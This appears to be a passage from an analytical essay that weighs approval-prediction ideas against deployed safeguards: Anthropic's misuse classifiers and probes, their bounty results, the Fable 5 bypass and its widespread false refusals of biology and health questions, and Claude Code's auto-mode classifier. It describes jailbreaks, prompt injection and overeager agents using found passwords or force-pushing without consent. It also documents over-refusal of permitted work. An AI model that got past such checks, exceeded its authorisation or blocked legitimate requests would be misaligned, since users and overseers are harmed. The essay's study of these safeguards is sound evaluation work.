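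The first change replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt and then reassesses the whole conversation as the model writes its answer. This raised the compute needed for the safeguards by half, because the older design had used a smaller model to check answers.

The second change was a cascade. A first-stage classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second stage, which is more accurate but uses more compute. A false alarm in the first stage takes some extra computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so developers can set that stage's threshold low.

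Suppose that the first stage costs 1 unit per exchange and the second stage costs 3, which is roughly the ratio in Anthropic's system. Running only the second stage on 1,000 exchanges would cost 3,000 units. The cascade sends about 10% of exchanges to the second stage, so its cost is

1,000 × 1 + 100 × 3 = 1,300 units.

The first stage accounts for 1,000 of those 1,300 units, or 77%, even though it uses less compute per exchange than the second. Anthropic also switched to newer models and a more efficient pipeline, so the second stage alone uses about a third as much compute as the earlier exchange classifier. Together, the two savings should reduce the system's compute by a factor of almost seven. Cunningham and colleagues report a factor of 5.4, so these round numbers must leave out some of the compute.

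The drawback of a cascade is that an attack succeeds if it gets past either stage, so the system can't block more attacks than the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second blocks 95% of those, the system blocks 93%.

#### Adding a probe

Because the first stage dominated the cost, the final version replaces it with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

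P(harmful | text so far) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the activations from all layers, *w* is the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing extra. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

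Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, standard training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. The researchers instead give most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with little penalty, while a confident false alarm is penalized heavily. The researchers also average the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd token doesn't trigger a block.

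The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. In the example above, this comes to 55 × 3 = 165 units per 1,000 exchanges, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's total, which matches the saving the researchers report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The final score for these exchanges combines the probe and the second-stage classifier:

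*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier),

where each *z* is a score before σ turns it into a probability. Suppose an attack fools the classifier, which gives a score of −3 (a 5% probability of harm), but not the probe, which gives a score of 2 (88%). The combined score is −0.25, or 44%. Whether the system blocks the exchange depends on the threshold, but fooling the classifier no longer settles the matter.

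Combining the probe with a classifier works best if the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe and a classifier agreed less closely than two classifiers did, and the combination stopped more attacks than either alone. Because these were recordings, the attackers could not adapt to the probe. The researchers also chose the best weights for each combination on the same data they used to measure success, which slightly inflates the results. Equal weights did almost as well, however.

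### How many bypasses did people find?

Anthropic tested each version by paying red-teamers to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards.

| System | Cost of safeguards (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
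|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The final system had 73% fewer vulnerabilities per attempt than the first and cost 96.5% less. The cost saving is well established, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system were no more robust than the first, a result at least this good would still occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. A difference from the first system at least that large would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger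 than it is.

For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking guides, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. All three changes probably helped the attackers. But Anthropic reduced the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from looking for them.

Participants found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions against the first system, which took an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. They found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none against either of the last two systems. They spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

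A universal jailbreak can exist even if a bounty programme doesn't find one. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in a footnote but not in their table of results. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks, however good the classifier was.

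### The bypass of Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported bypass contributed to the withdrawal of two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with classifiers meant to prevent uses such as cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both for everyone.

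According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) instead attributes the discovery to government officials. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns. The bypass seems to have prompted the dispute, but it may not fully explain the order.

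Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the bypass narrow and objected to the withdrawal. In later tests, Anthropic found that much weaker models could produce the same exploit code. It had also given Fable 5 a wide "safety margin" by setting the classifiers' thresholds to block many requests that were probably harmless, accepting more false refusals in exchange for fewer serious misses. A small breach would then be likely to expose only those probably harmless requests, and Anthropic says this is what happened.

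Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notification and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June.

Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, and none had emerged by 30 June. These favourable results come from the developer's account, which includes no bypass rate to compare with the earlier systems. Despite the testing, the government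 learned of a narrower bypass within three days of release.

The number of bypasses indicates little about how much damage they could do. Anthropic has begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The draft criteria are how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Fable 5 bypass would score low on the first criterion.

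### The November 2026 release pause

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

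The essay also separately announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei described the training delay as proactive, not a response to an incident.

Amodei's explanation implies that a classifier can become inadequate without getting any worse. Suppose one serious attack in 10,000 succeeds, and a successful attack on the next model could do ten times as much damage. The success rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 to keep the expected damage the same. The quoted passage gives no figures for the standard Anthropic thinks it needs to meet or for the shortfall.

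### Do these classifiers support claims 3 and 6?

Claim 3 is that predictions of approval can supply defaults and constraints. The classifiers clearly supply constraints, with overhead low enough for everyday use. They also refuse little ordinary traffic, about 0.05% in the final 2026 system. However, most of this evidence concerns weapons, where a written policy can be unusually clear. Cybersecurity is harder because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things, and Anthropic needed a much wider safety margin there.

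The constraints make violations rare and difficult, but not impossible. This may be enough in the arrangement Drexler describes, where accuracy on ordinary plans matters most. The red-teaming results are more relevant if someone trains the planner against the filter.

The part of claim 3 about defaults has much less support. The closest example is Fable 5's switch to an older model, which still gives the user a reply after a block. But the classifier only triggers the switch, and Anthropic chose the replacement model in advance.

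Drexler also expects other checks to catch some of a predictor's mistakes. Fable 5 has several, including training to decline dangerous requests and later analysis of misuse patterns. But Anthropic paused the release of newer models when it judged the classifiers inadequate, so it evidently didn't think the other checks could compensate.

Claim 6 is that deployment at scale and public challenges to "fool the AI" can improve a predictor. Anthropic's bounties are close to what Drexler had in mind, since outsiders search for cases that the system gets wrong and the developer uses what they find. After the 2025 challenge, Anthropic said it would use the results in later versions. The retraining of Fable 5's classifier is more direct evidence, since Anthropic corrected a reported error in less than three weeks. That shows that developers can fix a known bypass, but not that the classifier became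 better at stopping unknown ones. The lower vulnerability rate of the 2026 system is better evidence of general improvement, but Anthropic changed the models and the design at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the bounties alone.

Bounties also give some people who find a bypass a reason to report it. They probably won't persuade someone who wants to use the bypass, so developers also need to look for unreported attacks. For Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this harmed its relations with customers.

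These programmes differ from Drexler's proposal mainly in that they pay only for misses. His challenges would collect wrong predictions of any kind, including cases where the model expects people to reject an acceptable request. A developer who receives only examples of misses can respond by blocking more of everything, and Fable 5's new classifier did flag more harmless coding requests. A programme closer to Drexler's idea would also pay people for finding harmless requests that the classifier blocks.

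## How often do they refuse what people would have approved?

Anthropic's 2025 Constitutional Classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of real customer requests. Anthropic reports a rate of 0.05% for the 2026 version, a fall of 87%. Cunningham and colleagues measured the newer rate in a shadow deployment. For a month, they ran the system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any, and counted those it would have refused. The count includes any correct refusals, so false refusals made up at most 0.05% of those requests.

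The comparison with 2025 slightly overstates the new design's improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the 2025 system, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Their two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, both less than the final system. Most of the fall from 0.38% therefore came from something other than the final design, and the choice of thresholds probably contributed. The researchers had tuned the earlier systems to refuse about 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

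### Why most blocks can be wrong

As in the earlier threshold example, harmful requests are so rare that most blocks may be mistakes, even at 0.05%. Let *h* be the share of exchanges that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless exchanges that it blocks. Then

share of blocks that are correct = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and blocks 0.05% of the rest. Only the 0.05% figure comes from a real system.

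| | Harmful (100) | Harmless (9,999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Allowed | 5 | about 9,994,900 |

The classifier blocks about 5,100 exchanges, and fewer than 2% of those blocks are correct. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could block only about one in every 105,000 harmless exchanges.

The classifier wrongly refuses about 53 exchanges for every harmful one it stops. Most people would accept that ratio if the harmful exchanges were serious attempts to build a weapon, but it would be unreasonable for a filter that looks for rude jokes.

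The trade-off also depends on who gets the false refusals. If 0.05% of requests were falsely refused and the refusals were spread evenly, a person who sent 2,000 requests a year would get about one. If biologists sent 1% of the traffic and got all the false refusals, the overall rate would be the same, but a biologist who sent 2,000 requests a year would have one in 20 blocked, or about 100, and everyone else would have none.

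Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their separate classifiers to refuse the same share of WildChat conversations, but the probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often. This suggests that two systems with the same average refusal rate can differ in how often they flag harmless requests from scientists.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

In its 9 June 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Requests they flagged went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and warned that some of the flagged requests would be harmless.

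The 5% can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05%, because the 5% counts sessions and the 0.05% counts single requests. A session may contain dozens of requests, and it counts if even one is flagged. The Fable 5 classifiers also covered a much wider range of requests. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough for such a capable model, so it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

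Users soon found that "most requests" included very simple ones. A writer at the newsletter Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and was downgraded, according to its article *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. A day or so later, the same question got a normal answer. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that the model could not explain what a prion is without switching. It also quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

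Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, wrote in a bug report that the first message of nearly every Claude Code session on his account caused a switch to Opus 4.8, even when the message was only a greeting. The Register covered the report in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* and noted that Anthropic had not immediately responded to its request for refusal figures.

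#### The hidden safeguard

AI researchers objected most to a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic had not made visible to users. Fortune (2026) traced the backlash to a paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. According to the paragraph, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic would respond to requests for help with building frontier language models by making Fable 5's answers less effective, rather than by switching to another model. It could do this by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations, for example.

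A person who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere, but someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may believe it or blame the model. Critics also worried that the safeguard would spoil academic tests of Fable 5, because researchers could not tell whether a poor result reflected the model's ability.

Anthropic reversed the decision the next day and said these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It explained, in a statement Willison also quotes, that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses, and that hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. Anthropic concluded that hiding the safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a safeguard also undermines claim 6, that deployment at scale can improve a predictor, because users can't report errors they don't see.

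#### The August revision

Anthropic's retraining of the cybersecurity classifier in June added false refusals during routine coding. The next large change, announced on 7 August in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic said it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, and that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

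To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now usually reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

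Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve a good or a bad purpose), but it gives no miss rate from before or after the change. The 85% cut in fallbacks could come from better separation of harmful and harmless requests, a more permissive rule, or both. Anthropic's account suggests both, but the published figures don't show how much protection the change removed, if any.

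The newest version, Claude Fable 5.2, still works much the same way. Its safeguards automatically route many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

### Who gets the false refusals?

Earlier over-refusal benchmarks, such as XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024), mainly tested whether language models themselves would refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In 2026, several outside groups measured Fable 5's classifiers, all before the August revision.

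The most careful of these tests, *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026), used 500 common health searches by members of the public, taken from the HealthSearchQA benchmark. Each was entered into Fable 5 once between 9 and 12 June. The classifier sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8, including 88.9% of those about cancer and 79.3% of those about reproductive health. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, answered about 90% of those rerouted questions.

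A question's wording seemed to matter more than its danger. Questions containing "survive" went to the fallback 95% of the time, and those containing "cured" 87% of the time. Questions about a patient's prospects went there 63.1% of the time, but questions about treatment never did. Adiniaev and colleagues used the first 500 questions in alphabetical order rather than a random sample, and questions that start with the same word tend to ask similar things. The overall rate could well be different for the full set, but the contrast between subjects is too large to dismiss.

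A much smaller anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, including one about natural selection in giraffes, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5 blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions, but with so few questions, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The difference between biology and mathematics, where Fable 5 blocked nothing, is much less likely to be due to chance.

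Organisations that compare AI models had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results, which appear below with the other two tests.

| Requests | Share diverted or refused | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All Fable 5 sessions | under 5% | Anthropic |
| Artificial Analysis's index of mixed tasks | about 8% | *Claude's Benchmark Problems* |
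| Long tasks in Agents' Last Exam | about 35% | *Claude's Benchmark Problems* |
| Consumer health questions | 48.6% | Adiniaev and colleagues |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% | *Claude's Benchmark Problems* |
| Exam questions in high-school biology | 15 of 15 | *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* |
| Exam questions in computer security | 0 of 15 | *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* |
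| Exam questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* |

The later rows are consistent with the first. Most people use a chatbot for writing, office work, code and similar tasks, so a classifier can block nearly all biology requests and still affect few sessions. The two cybersecurity results probably differ because the testers asked for different things. The exam questions were about concepts, while the classifier may respond mainly to code and practical tasks.

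Vals AI's scores show how an average can hide the effect of safeguards on particular subjects. The company scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. The overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered nearly 38% of those questions. A chemist would find the safeguards hard to work with, even though they barely affect the overall index.

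### Did the classifier misapply the policy, or was the policy strict?

A user may see the same notice whether the classifier misapplied the policy and blocked something the policy allows, or correctly applied a policy that is stricter than the user's own judgment. Only misapplication counts directly against approval prediction. The principal here is Anthropic, so a classifier that enforces Anthropic's strict rule has predicted the right party's decision, even if the result annoys the user.

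The giraffe question seems to have been blocked because of a strict policy. Anthropic had decided to block almost all biology at launch, which included questions about natural selection. Under that policy, the share of exam questions that Fable 5 blocked, 36%, isn't the classifier's error rate. The tester counted every block of a harmless question as a mistake. That standard is sensible, but Anthropic hadn't trained the classifier to apply it.

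It is harder to tell whether the classifier misapplied its rule to the health questions. A rule against nearly all biology might cover them, but then it is surprising that about half got through. However, it is hard to think of a sensible rule that would allow every question about treating a disease and block most questions about surviving it. That pattern suggests the classifier was reacting to alarming words, which would mean it misapplied the rule.

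Even a blocked greeting may not be an error, because the classifier may have read more than the message the user typed. On the later Claude Opus 5, the classifier also checks memory, files, search results and connected tools, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. If Fable 5's classifier did the same, a disease modeller's saved notes could have triggered it, rather than the greeting. An outsider would need the written policy and everything the classifier read to settle such cases, and users normally have neither.

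Anthropic's own view of the blocked requests also makes the distinction less clear. It calls the blocks in its safety margin false positives, so it evidently doesn't disapprove of those requests. The classifier matched the written policy but not the principal's considered approval.

Anthropic chose such a broad rule because it did not yet trust a classifier to draw a finer line while people were trying to trick it. That is indirect evidence against approval prediction, or at least against what predictors could do in June 2026. The August revision weakens this evidence because Anthropic removed most of the blocks in about two months, mostly by writing better rules and retraining, so much of the problem seems to have been unfinished work.

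The remaining refusals mostly involve dual-use research, where better rules can help only to a limited extent. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could send the same question about growing a virus. As with the nurse's question about a lethal dose, the message leaves out the facts that would decide whether the principal approves. Toxicology was also still on Anthropic's restricted list in August.

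The launch version of the biology classifier worked rather like a crude predictor of concern, since it reacted to a request's subject without predicting whether people would approve the request. Under Drexler's claim 5, the system would refer such cases to a person. But a company with millions of users can't have an expert examine each doubtful request while the user waits, so it needs another way to handle these requests.

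### Fallback models, verified access and appeals

A fallback makes a false refusal less harmful to the user but doesn't make the classifier more accurate. The user loses only the difference in quality between the two models, which is small for a question about protein but can be larger for difficult work. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, compared with a pass rate of 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not account for the whole gap.

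The arrangement also requires a second model that is useful and much less dangerous. Anthropic judged Opus 5 less risky in biology, so it answers biology questions without a fallback. If the weaker models catch up with today's Fable 5, Anthropic will have to guard them too or accept more risk.

Some users didn't get a fallback. In June, software that used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface received a refusal unless its developers had set up the fallback themselves. The anonymous tester got an error message in Claude Code and pointed out that one such error could halt a job shared by several agents. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also reports that harmless requests stopped some users' sessions mid-task. When Claude Code did use a fallback, it recorded this in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search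 the logs to learn which model had replied.

Verified access supplies the missing information by having professionals prove who they are and what they do. The developer then applies looser safeguards to their requests. Anthropic runs one programme for life scientists and another for security teams, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the second as covering several of its newest models. OpenAI has a similar programme for life-science institutions, and it reviews each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

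The base-rate formula shows why a looser threshold makes sense for vetted users. In the earlier illustration, one exchange in 100,000 was harmful. If vetting reduces that to one in a million, only about 0.2% of the same classifier's blocks are correct, and loosening the threshold prevents many wrongful blocks for each extra harmful exchange it misses. The risk is that a vetted user who means harm, or someone who steals a vetted user's account, faces weaker safeguards than the general public. According to an earlier Anthropic document on its safeguards, staff vet these users by hand, checking both their information security and their organisation's legitimacy.

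Verification doesn't help people who have no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI offers its programme only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement. A student, or a patient who wants to know the survival rate for a cancer, is unlikely to apply to any such programme. The August revision of the policy was the useful remedy for them.

An appeal would replace the classifier's judgment with a person's, so it is the closest of these remedies to considered approval. In the illustration, reviewing each of the 5,100 blocks for five minutes would take about 425 hours. A large company could manage that, though not reading all 10 million exchanges. But the decision would often come too late to be useful, and attackers could appeal too.

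The options in Anthropic's help pages are more limited. A user can switch off the automatic fallback, edit the blocked message and try again, or send it to a weaker model. Trying again isn't really an appeal, because the same classifier checks the edited message. It also lets an attacker experiment. Partly for this reason, Anthropic charges for some requests blocked before the model produces any output, including those its biology classifier stops, so a biologist can pay for a harmless question that was refused. Anthropic says the categories it charges for had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but doesn't give the rates.

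Successful appeals could also supply training examples that bounties for bypasses leave out. Each would be a harmless request that the classifier wrongly blocked, along with a person's considered verdict. Anthropic also keeps customer data for 30 days, which it says will help it find false positives as well as attacks. But with stored data alone, someone at Anthropic has to notice the mistake, and the user who knows why the request was harmless has no part in the review.

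## Can a classifier stand in for a person approving an agent's actions?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before it ran most commands. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, gives most of those decisions to a classifier. This classifier is the closest match in wide use to Drexler's approval predictor, because it receives a proposed action, judges whether the user has authorised it, and does none of the user's work. According to *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's product documentation, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

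Anthropic tuned the classifier for two common problems. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it found. A mistaken agent misjudges what its action will affect, perhaps because it takes a shared server for a test machine. The classifier can also stop an agent hijacked through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file.

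### How auto mode decides

Claude Code sorts each action into one of three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do actions covered by narrow rules that the user set earlier.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control, software that records every change to a project.
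3. The classifier reviews almost everything else, including web requests, changes outside the project and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

Many users had set very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program. Auto mode suspends these rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages, similar to the cascade in Constitutional Classifiers. The first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single yes-or-no token. If it flags the action, the second stage receives the same input and reasons in writing before it decides. Both stages are prompted language models, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

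The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests the agent wants to carry out. Claude Code removes the agent's prose because the agent could use it to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes tool results, because planted instructions would appear there. If a planted instruction leads the agent to send passwords to a strange address, the classifier never reads the instruction, but it can still see that the user didn't ask for that.

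Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Including the prose and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The chosen design also has a limitation: if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

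#### The written standard

The classifier applies rules written in ordinary prose, in an order set out in Anthropic's configuration guide. Hard rules block an action whatever the user says. Soft rules block destructive actions unless an exception applies or the user has explicitly asked for that exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

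Anthropic supplies the default rules, and companies and individual users can add their own. A developer's exception can override a company's soft rule but not a hard one. The classifier therefore acts on behalf of several parties, and the rules' order of precedence settles some of their disagreements in advance.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user decides. Under Drexler's claim 5, the system would instead ask the user when the model is unsure. Auto mode only counts blocks, so it doesn't ask the user about an action that the classifier narrowly allows.

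### What the classifier catches and misses

Anthropic published three sets of results with the launch in March.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False refusals | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. On the overeager actions, it also wrongly clears some that the first stage had flagged:

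(17% − 6.6%) / (100% − 6.6%) ≈ 11%.

That is a good trade for a tool people use all day. Even at a false refusal rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false refusal. The agent usually recovers by trying something else, so most false refusals lead to only one retry.

The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate for actions like these could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may well be harder for a classifier to catch too.

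In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that the command would delete something or overwrite shared history, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as consent to a force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of one similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

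This error fits Drexler's distinction between concern and approval. The classifier was good at predicting that the user would care about the action, but worse at predicting whether the user had agreed to it. Drexler's remedy would be to ask the user in these cases. The current rules instead tighten the standard for consent by requiring the user to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Each approval normally covers one action. These rules address the typical miss, but the documentation gives no new miss rate for the 52 cases.

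### Do people do any better?

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of the 17% miss rate with the performance of the people who actually answer these prompts, rather than with that of a careful engineer. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

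The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped six. Subtracting gives 137 commands that both stopped (937 − 800) and 110 that neither stopped (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
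| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom-right corner of the table matters because Drexler relies on different checks making different mistakes. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers should have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They stopped six, a shortfall that is unlikely to be chance. Some of the commands were probably less obviously dangerous, so both tended to miss them. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and it would have brought back all the prompts.

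Fatigue explains part of the testers' poor result. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. But even early in a session they missed about five in six, so shorter sessions would not have solved the problem.

There are reasons to expect a smaller gap in ordinary use. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted. An engineer responsible for a company's production servers would presumably read more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier typically misses commands that the user might have wanted. Anthropic ran the study on its own product, and the published results don't include how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. That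 rate matters because a classifier that blocked everything would also have stopped all 1,053.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session on a scale of 0 to 10. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

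This comparison covers real work, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would fall without any improvement in safety. The grader was also an AI judge, and such judges can be biased.

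### A test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test with much worse results. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests about four routine tasks: deleting old branches of a project, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The user's general aim is always clear, but the exact target, extent or risk of the action may not be. A typical request is to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds similarly named jobs, some of which the user has no authority over.

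For each request, a fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised. A language model then compared each of the agent's actions with that rule. A person checked 50 of the model's judgments and agreed with 44. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Actions | Unsafe | Unsafe actions allowed | Miss rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
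| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits in the second tier | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |

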